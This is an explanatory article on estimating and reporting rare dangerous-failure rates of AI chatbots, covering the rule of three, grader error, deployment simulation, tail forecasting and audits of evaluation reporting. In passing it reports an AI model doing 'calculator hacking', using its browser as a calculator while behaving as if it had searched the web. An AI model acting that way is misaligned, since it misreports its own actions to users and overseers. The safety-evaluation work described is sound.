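More base questions would also help with the other half of the agency's March result, which was no dangerous answers in 300. A test of that size can easily miss a rare failure, but a clean result still rules out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

### What 300 clean answers rule out

Let p be the true rate of dangerous answers, and suppose for now that the answers are independent. Each answer is safe with probability 1 − p, so n answers are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

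- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the last line the rule of three. With 300 answers it gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. If each conversation contains one answer, the agency's clean test is compatible with roughly 9,900 dangerous answers in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

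The bound means that if the failure rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would find at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 1%, because a probability for the rate itself requires a starting assumption. If we assume before the test that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance of m more clean answers after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean answers, the chance is about 50% that the next 300 are all clean and about 0.03% that the next million are.

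| Failure rate to rule out | Dangerous answers in a million conversations | Answers needed if none fails | Answers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Even these numbers understate how large a test the agency should plan. Suppose the agency requires a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 and the chatbot's true rate is half that. The chatbot would get through 300,000 answers without a failure only 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test despite meeting the requirement. The agency should also fix the number of questions in advance, because adding questions until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

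Once a test finds a failure or two, the rule of three no longer applies, and the usual confidence interval formula works badly. For one failure in 300, it gives a range from −0.3% to 1.0%. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the probabilities of each possible count and gives 0.01% to 1.8%. For ten failures in 10,000, the same method still gives a range from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Developers often report that they observed zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that recorded no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11%, by the rule of three.

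### Six wordings of one question

The agency's 300 answers aren't independent, because answers to the six wordings of a base question tend to succeed or fail together. Kaplan therefore treats each base question as the independent unit.

A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same base question. With a correlation of 0.5:

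- effective number of answers = 300/(1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 86
- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/86) ≈ 3.4%

This correction is rough, because statisticians designed it for averages, not counts of zero. Another common model of clustering (the beta-binomial) gives a bound of 2.4% for the same correlation. The larger problem is that the agency can't measure the correlation between dangerous answers when it has seen none. It could use the correlation between ordinary mistakes in its test, but dangerous mistakes may cluster differently. The cautious choice is to count only the 50 base questions, which raises the bound to 5.8%.

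### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

Suppose the agency asked the chatbot the same 300 questions 1,000 times each and all 300,000 answers were safe. That would be strong evidence about those 300 questions, but it would barely change the bound for new ones. If 1% of possible questions always led to a dangerous answer, a set of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them, no matter how many times the agency repeated the set.

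NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on similar ones), and the distinction has the most practical effect here. NIST compared methods for estimating both, using 22 models and three benchmarks. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from variation in a model's replies, so the usual formula, standard deviation divided by √n, gives intervals that are too wide. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy because it also covers the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

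The publication recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. These statistical models need more assumptions than a simple average but can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They also separate variation between questions from variation between replies to the same question. In one comparison, language models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, reading tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Replies to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the argument task, but performance varied more between questions. A tester would therefore gain more from adding new questions on the table task, and relatively more from repeating questions on the argument task.

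Many published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The leaderboard's intervals count only variation between reruns of its 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

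The choice of judge can matter even more. Messing had three judge models mark 141 replies from a safety benchmark, AILuminate, and split the variance of the average score by source. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance, while the wording of the judges' instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Across the safety test and a political labelling test, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the confidence intervals should have been about two to three times as wide.

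Collecting more data with the same judge and instructions doesn't remove the error that comes from choosing them. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, simple 95% intervals from one judge did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average across all judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion. Using three judges and three sets of instructions cut the projected standard error on the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost.

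### Failures that the grader misses

If the agency's grader recognises only 80% of dangerous answers, the test records failures at a rate of 0.8p. The bound for independent answers then comes from (1 − 0.8p)^300 = 0.05, which gives 1.24%. This weakness adds to the effect of clustering:

| Assumptions about the 300 clean answers | Upper bound | Dangerous answers in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
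| Independent, perfect grader | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| Independent, grader catches 80% | 1.24% | 12,400 |
| Correlation of 0.5, perfect grader | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5, grader catches 80% | 4.3% | 43,000 |

The agency would have to measure the 80%, for example by having benefits advisers write 50 dangerous answers and mix them in with the real ones. If the grader caught 45 of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 80%, by the same kind of calculation as before. The rate could be lower on real answers than on planted ones. If the misses all concern one subject, such as residence rules, the test can't be used to set a bound for that subject. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that allows a judge's reliability to vary between kinds of answer.

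In a larger test, false alarms become the bigger problem. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify that a failure rate is below a limit when a judge model misses some failures and flags some good answers. People mark a small set of answers to estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good answers. The judge then marks a large set, and the system passes if the share of answers flagged is low enough after allowing for uncertainty in both estimates.

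This becomes demanding when failures are rare. Suppose the agency wants to show that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, and its judge marks 100,000 answers. On a separate set of 50 dangerous and 950 safe answers, the judge flagged 80% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. If exactly 1% of answers were dangerous, the judge should flag about 2.78% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%). With the allowance that Feng and colleagues recommend, the chatbot passes only if the judge flags less than about 2.03%. The judge would flag about 2.0% of answers from a chatbot that never gave a dangerous one, so even that chatbot would barely pass, and one that gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 would probably fail. Nearly all of the allowance comes from uncertainty about the judge's false alarm rate.

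The agency can avoid most of this by having advisers read every flagged answer. At a 2% false-alarm rate, that means about 6,000 answers out of 300,000. Only the missed failures then remain as a source of error.

In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a failure-rate limit of 25%, the method kept the false certification rate at about the intended 5%. It was more likely to pass a good system than human labels alone were, but only when the judge was accurate enough. The 25% limit is far above a rate of one in 10,000, and Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. They suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds in those cases.

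### Questions from real use

The calculations so far assume the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. The agency didn't draw its base questions from real enquiries, so the bound applies only to the kinds of question it tested, and nobody knows what share of the website's enquiries those make up. Suppose 5% of claimants ask about residence rules and the test includes no such questions. The chatbot could get all of those questions wrong, and the overall failure rate could then be nearly 6% (5% plus 0.99% of the other 95%), even if the answers were independent and the grader made no mistakes.

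A random sample can also miss a rare kind of conversation entirely. If one conversation in 2,000 involves a claimant in an unusual position, a random test of 300 will include none about 86% of the time, while a million conversations will include about 500. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that forecasts of extreme failures are unreliable in this situation because they are based only on the ordinary cases.

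*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI builds a test from real conversations. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader checks these replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates.

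Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and live systems, and little from changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better on the rates that changed most.

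Even a random sample of real conversations is subject to the rule of three. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the rule's figure for 100,000 conversations in which it never appears. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

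When a kind of misbehaviour has a count of zero, its rate can be estimated as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of conversations. This estimate is never zero, so two small rates can be compared as a ratio. For the agency's March test it would be 0.17%, about a sixth of the upper bound, so readers shouldn't mistake it for a limit on the risk.

The agency has no access to ChatGPT's traffic, but it could sample enquiries that claimants have already sent to its helpline. Williams and colleagues predicted rates to within a factor of 2.4 on average even from WildChat, an old public collection of chats, compared with 1.75 from recent private data.

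### Forecasting failures from near misses

A single safe reply hides how close the model came to giving a dangerous one. A question that leads to a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts will almost always pass, as will a question that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that haven't yet appeared in a test:

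1. Take between 100 and 1,000 questions from the same source as the questions people will ask.
2. For each question, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can ask the question many times, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
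4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, let S be the share of questions that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Among n questions, the most dangerous one should lie near the point where S = 1/n. Solving for the score gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line in step 4 is an assumption taken from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight.

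Suppose a test finds that the worst question in 100 has a failure probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. (The figures are invented, and two points replace the usual ten to keep the arithmetic short.) The quantity −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. A straight line in step 4 means that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
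|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst question | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 25.6% |
| Source | Test | Test | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast |

Testing each of the 1,000 questions once would most likely have revealed no failures. But in a month with a million questions, at least one claimant can be expected to ask a question on which the chatbot fails a quarter of the time.

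To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results for up to 90,000 questions, or more in some simulations. They also tested a simpler alternative, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses the edge of the curve to estimate the extremes. That curve depends mainly on ordinary questions, and a small error in its shape becomes a large error far from the middle.

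| Quantity forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst question | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of questions above a set failure probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure overall, from 1,000 questions | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

These factors are converted from the study's average errors, which it reports as powers of ten. An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but individual errors varied widely, and forecasts from bigger samples were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method was also less likely to make a model look safer than it was. It underestimated the worst question's failure probability 34% of the time, compared with 72%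 for the log-normal method.

Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, three-quarters of the forecasts were right about whether the worst question would produce the behaviour more than half the time. The study assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, and it extrapolates by at most a factor of 1,000.

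The agency could make little use of this method yet, because ten of its 50 base questions would be a fifth of the test, too large a share to represent the extremes. It would first need several hundred questions from real claimants, with perhaps 100 replies to each.

### Making failures common enough to count

Developers and others with access to a model's internals can reduce the number of replies they need to sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

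Their shortcut is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collect its replies, and give each harmful reply a weight w:

w = (probability that the original model writes this reply)/(probability that the unsafe version writes it)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the harmful replies' weights divided by the total number of replies. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate for the original model is then 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need tens of thousands of replies to measure such a rate. In the study, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

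The weights correct for the unsafe version's greater tendency to misbehave, but the sample may still miss kinds of failure that this version rarely produces. A few replies with very large weights can also dominate the result. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about making people feel inferior because of their gender, and Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the first figure by direct sampling, but the direction of the change is another reason not to draw conclusions from one wording. An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), applied importance sampling to the questions instead of the replies.

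Reichherzer and colleagues start from the fine-tuning that was supposed to suppress a failure. One of their examples is a model trained to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. Their method works backwards from that training:

1. Compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each token before and after fine-tuning, and push them in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common.
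2. Use unlabelled replies to choose how far to push. The failure should be frequent, but not so frequent that its rate is levelling off.
3. Collect about 1,000 replies at that setting, count the failures, and calculate from their token probabilities how quickly the rate falls as the push gets weaker. Then extend that line back to the original model.

The researchers acknowledge that such an extrapolation would normally seem reckless, so they checked it against direct counts. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. It requires the full token probabilities from both versions of the model, which the agency's API doesn't provide.

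### Why a search finds failures but gives no rate

Red teamers look for failures by writing prompts likely to cause them or by having software improve the prompts. If a red team tries 1,000 prompts on the benefits chatbot and 40 produce dangerous advice, the agency has 40 problems to fix. But the 4% failure rate depends on the red team's skill as well as the chatbot's safety. A better team might reach 20% with the same chatbot, and real claimants might never send anything like those prompts.

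To turn these findings into a rate, the agency would need to know how often claimants send similar messages. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss common ones because it was aimed at the wrong place or stopped too early. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like.

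Some methods search for rare failures while estimating how often they occur in a known starting distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Its method generates random prompts, keeps the tenth (say) that produce the longest replies, generates variations on those, and repeats. If three rounds each keep a tenth, and 30% of the final group produce replies over the length limit, the estimated rate among the original random prompts is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

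This method needs only ordinary access to the model and as few as 200 replies. However, the prompts are token sequences generated by a mathematical procedure, and changing that procedure changed the rates substantially. The researchers describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The agency could combine search and sampling more simply by testing risky subjects more heavily and then correcting for their share of the traffic. Suppose residence questions make up 2% of conversations. The agency tests 1,500 of them and finds 6 dangerous answers, then tests 1,500 other questions and finds none. The residence questions contribute about 80 dangerous answers per million conversations (2% × 0.4%). The other 98% could still contribute almost 2,000 per million, even though the test found none. Testing risky subjects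 more heavily is a good way to find faults, but the bound on the total depends on how much ordinary traffic the agency tests.

### The older argument about software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago in software for aircraft and other life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the failure rates such systems require. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their earlier paper on the subject. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

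Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models predict future failures from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, but they still require enormous amounts of testing. In the other approach, separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption of independence as a basis for claiming very low failure rates. The same problem arises when a provider puts a safety filter behind a chatbot. If the chatbot fails once in 1,000 answers and the filter misses one failure in 1,000, only one dangerous answer in a million should get through. But inputs that make the chatbot fail may also make the filter fail, especially if both are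 language models trained on similar text.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system may meet a very demanding requirement even though nobody can demonstrate that it does. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also notes how difficult it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

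A common reply is that engineers rarely rely on testing alone, since they can also use evidence about how a system works and how similar systems have performed. If the agency could justify treating such evidence as equivalent to 10,000 clean answers, its bound would fall from 1% to about 0.03%. Such evidence is easiest to defend for conventional code. If the website copies benefit rates from an official table, programmers can inspect that step and test it thoroughly. Nobody can inspect a language model's weights in the same way, and a good record with last year's model may not apply to this year's. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify reliability in at least one important case, but probably not in every case.

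Monitoring can add trials that weren't practical during testing, and a staged release limits the harm while they accumulate. If the bound is 1%, opening the website to 1,000 conversations risks about 10 dangerous answers. If advisers read all 1,000 and find none, the agency has 1,300 answers without a dangerous one and a bound of 0.23%, so a further 10,000 conversations would risk about 23. If advisers found none in those either, the bound would fall to 0.027%, and the next 100,000 would risk about 27. The agency could therefore make each stage ten times larger than the last without greatly increasing the number of people it might harm per stage. But the advisers would have to read every conversation and recognise every dangerous answer, and the count might have to restart if the model behind the alias changed.

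## What published assessments disclose about their limits

The agency can work out the limits of its own test because it knows the date, the access route, the number of base questions and where they came from. Readers of someone else's score can do the same only if the report includes those details. Researchers have recently audited collections of benchmark results, developers' release reports and academic papers to check how often such details are reported. Most of these sources include the model's name and a score, but few include enough of the configuration for a reader to judge whether the score still applies.

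### Scores without settings

*Evaluation Cards* contains the largest of these audits, combining about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from common testing software, leaderboards and community contributions. The researchers also reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what should accompany a result. Two reviewers independently coded the 730 recommendations in those papers, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of about 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

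To meet the minimum for rerunning an ordinary test, a report had to give only the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum length of a reply. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required detail. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Tests of agents also required an evaluation plan and a statement of the evaluation's limits, but no result included either.

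Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included 0.0%. A blank field shows only that a setting didn't reach the shared database. Some developers may have published their settings in technical reports that the software didn't read, so the 0.0% probably understates how much they disclose.

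Readers can rarely check one report against another, because only one party reported results for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold does not account for chance variation, and without the settings nobody can tell how many of the 94 differences came from different configurations.

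Labels can also mislead. In one example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, which included its intended uses and known limitations.

### What developers report and what outsiders add

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They looked for seven topics, including bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic:

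- 0 for no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context

A second annotator independently scored 390 items as a check.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The quarterly figures for the 186 release reports alone work out to about 0.56. But the comparison exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers found outside papers and leaderboards by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias counted as a source on bias and lost no points for ignoring privacy, whereas a developer's release report got a zero for every topic it left out.

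Changes in one company's reporting are better evidence of why results go unreported. Meta published detailed bias results for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across developers, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. These companies had shown that they could report such results, so a lack of methods can't fully explain why they now report less. In one of ten interviews with developers, a participant said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental effects because the subject had become sensitive.

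Outsiders can measure bias by querying a model, but they depend on the developer for facts about training data, computing resources and labour. Reuel and colleagues scored only how much a report disclosed, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could still get a score of 3.

### Which system a paper tested

Academic papers have a similar problem, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). The researchers used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and select 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. For the 4,766 papers with readable full text, the screening model also extracted the test date and settings. Two people independently coded a sample, and the researchers used the 231 papers in the final human-checked set to correct for the model's errors in classifying conclusions.

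Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test. Of the papers that tested a reasoning model, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. In Kaplan's experiments, that setting alone changed behaviour by 30 points. Of the papers that tested a model that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

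Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may not learn that the paper tested one small model with reasoning and web search turned off.

The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Poor reporting makes this figure uncertain. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

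The researchers also had to guess which model papers meant by "ChatGPT" without a version, and counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Choosing the version by date instead lowered the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01 points. The typical paper was still behind the frontier under every alternative, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the 10.45 figure suggests. The study also does not show that the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model, because nobody reran the tests.

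### What is usually missing for each kind of failure

Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who examined 159 medical papers from leading journals. Together, the audits give a rough picture of what a reader can expect:

- For version drift, reports usually name the model but omit the date. Ko and colleagues found a model version in 96.9% of papers and a query date in 50.9%, far above the 18.4% in the broader literature. Without a date, a reader can't work out which model an alias pointed to.
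- For hidden access layers, 71.9% of the full-text papers in *Frontier Lag* described the prompting strategy. Reasoning, tools and output limits were usually missing. These are all settings the tester can choose. A report could list every one and still leave out the provider's router, filters and hidden system prompt.
- For context transfer, readers usually get a benchmark's name and an overall score. They get little about its intended use or about differences between groups of users. The quarterly figures from Reuel and colleagues imply that developers' release reports averaged about 0.7 out of 3 on unequal performance, less than a vague mention.
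- For contamination, 54.1% of the medical papers gave the model's training cutoff, which helps a reader rule out benchmarks published later. Only 6.3% said whether the model had web access. What was in the training data usually remains known only to the developer.
- For rare failures, reports give an average or a count, often without the information needed to calculate a bound. Only 15.1% of the medical papers dealt with randomness in the model's replies.

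### What rules and guidance require

Most of the documents meant to improve reporting are voluntary, and several are drafts. NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It contains nine practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. The International Network's guide was still citing the draft in July. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

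The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and sets out best practice, with no legal force. It covers outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It leaves out red teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it does not help an evaluator decide whether, for example, an English result applies to Spanish.

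The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers who choose to sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is sound for the test itself, and reproducibility means that someone else could repeat it.

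Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test existing models. They opened version 1.2, a proposal, for 60 days of comment in September 2026. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it.

The table shows the advice or requirement in each document that bears most directly on each kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | NIST draft | International Network guide | EU Code, Appendix 3 | VERSIO-AI |
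|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version drift | Document settings and track results | Record the model version, provider and version of the test code | Reproducibility | Exact model version and test date |
| Hidden access layers | Document settings | Name the provider and any known details of how it runs the model; state whether safeguards were on | Reproducibility | Access tier, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold |
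| Context transfer | Design for external validity; qualify claims | Make prompts and tasks resemble real use | External validity | The level of AI capability the claims refer to |
| Contamination | Consider publishing results for each question, and transcripts | Consider the risk; keep questions or answers private; turn off unnecessary internet access | Internal validity | Tool access |
| Rare failures | Quantify uncertainty; consider worst-case behaviour when stakes are high | Calculate how many questions are needed; use worst-case statistics for risk | Internal validity | Sampling settings |

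Some of these entries cover only a small part of the problem. For example, disclosing that a model had no web access doesn't show what it saw in training. The EU Code's terms are broad enough to cover all five failures, but an assessor and a regulator could disagree about how much evidence each term requires.

Other standards are harder to compare in this way. *Evaluation Cards* classes STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, as covering part of what a full report needs. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, including the 20 business days, concern how outsiders carry out an assessment. More time makes a better test possible, but readers still depend on the evaluator to report the test's limits. Minimum standards were still due in early December under the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors.

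A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for assessing AI in particular uses. Each assessment is designed around an organisation's own goals, with attention to real-world effects, which is closer to the agency's problem than a general benchmark is. The comment period on the draft closed on 6 October.

### Where the guidance falls short

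The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and doesn't advise how often to repeat it or what should trigger a retest. It also argues that the advice on qualified claims assumes technical readers, although insurers and other non-specialists now use the results. The Box Commons promotes independent certification of AI behaviour, so it has an interest in recommending more of it, but the missing retest advice is still a problem for anyone relying on a model alias, because the model behind it can change.

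Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a full disclosure of average accuracy would still omit reliability, which users need to know about. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. Suppose two agents both complete 70% of tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, so its owner can send those tasks to a person, but the other fails on different tasks each time, so its owner can't plan around the failures.

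The researchers therefore want NIST to recommend that evaluators repeat runs and report how much results vary on each task. They also want anyone making a claim about a system to specify whether a person will check its work. Accuracy of 90% may be good enough for a system that assists a benefits adviser, but not for a website that answers claimants unsupervised.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the questions used for the final score, because doing so inflates the score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. This leaves fewer questions for the final test, which can make the score less precise.

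For the agency, that would leave only 10 to 15 of its 50 base questions for the final test. If the chatbot answered none of those dangerously, and the agency counted each base question once, the upper bound on the failure rate would be between 18% and 26%, compared with 5.8% for all 50. According to the guide, its percentages for splitting the questions are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions matters more. The agency would do better to set aside a few questions for adjusting prompts, write many more for the final test, and report how many it used for each.

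The guide's check for faulty hosting is also unreliable if the developer hasn't published its settings. Evaluators are supposed to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. Without the settings, they may spend days looking for a hosting fault when the scores differ only because the developer allowed longer replies.

### The dispute over checklists

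The main argument for a checklist is that it makes omissions visible. If every report has a place for the test date, a reader can see at once when the date is missing, and an auditor can compare thousands of reports. A checklist can also be short. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that most papers could report the three core items in VERSIO-AI in about 500 characters, or roughly two sentences. These items are the exact model version, the level of capability that the claims refer to and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on.

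*Evaluation Cards* is more sceptical of manual forms, arguing that they take a lot of effort, duplicate work developers have already done for model documentation, and scatter information across incompatible records. Its system fills in what it can from existing sources, accepts partial records, and flags missing information, but gives no grades or pass marks.

Automation makes test settings easier to collect, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. The blanks in the researchers' own database show how little there is to collect. Evaluators still have to write down the test date and reasoning mode when they run the test, so a short form for them would work well alongside an automatic system for readers.

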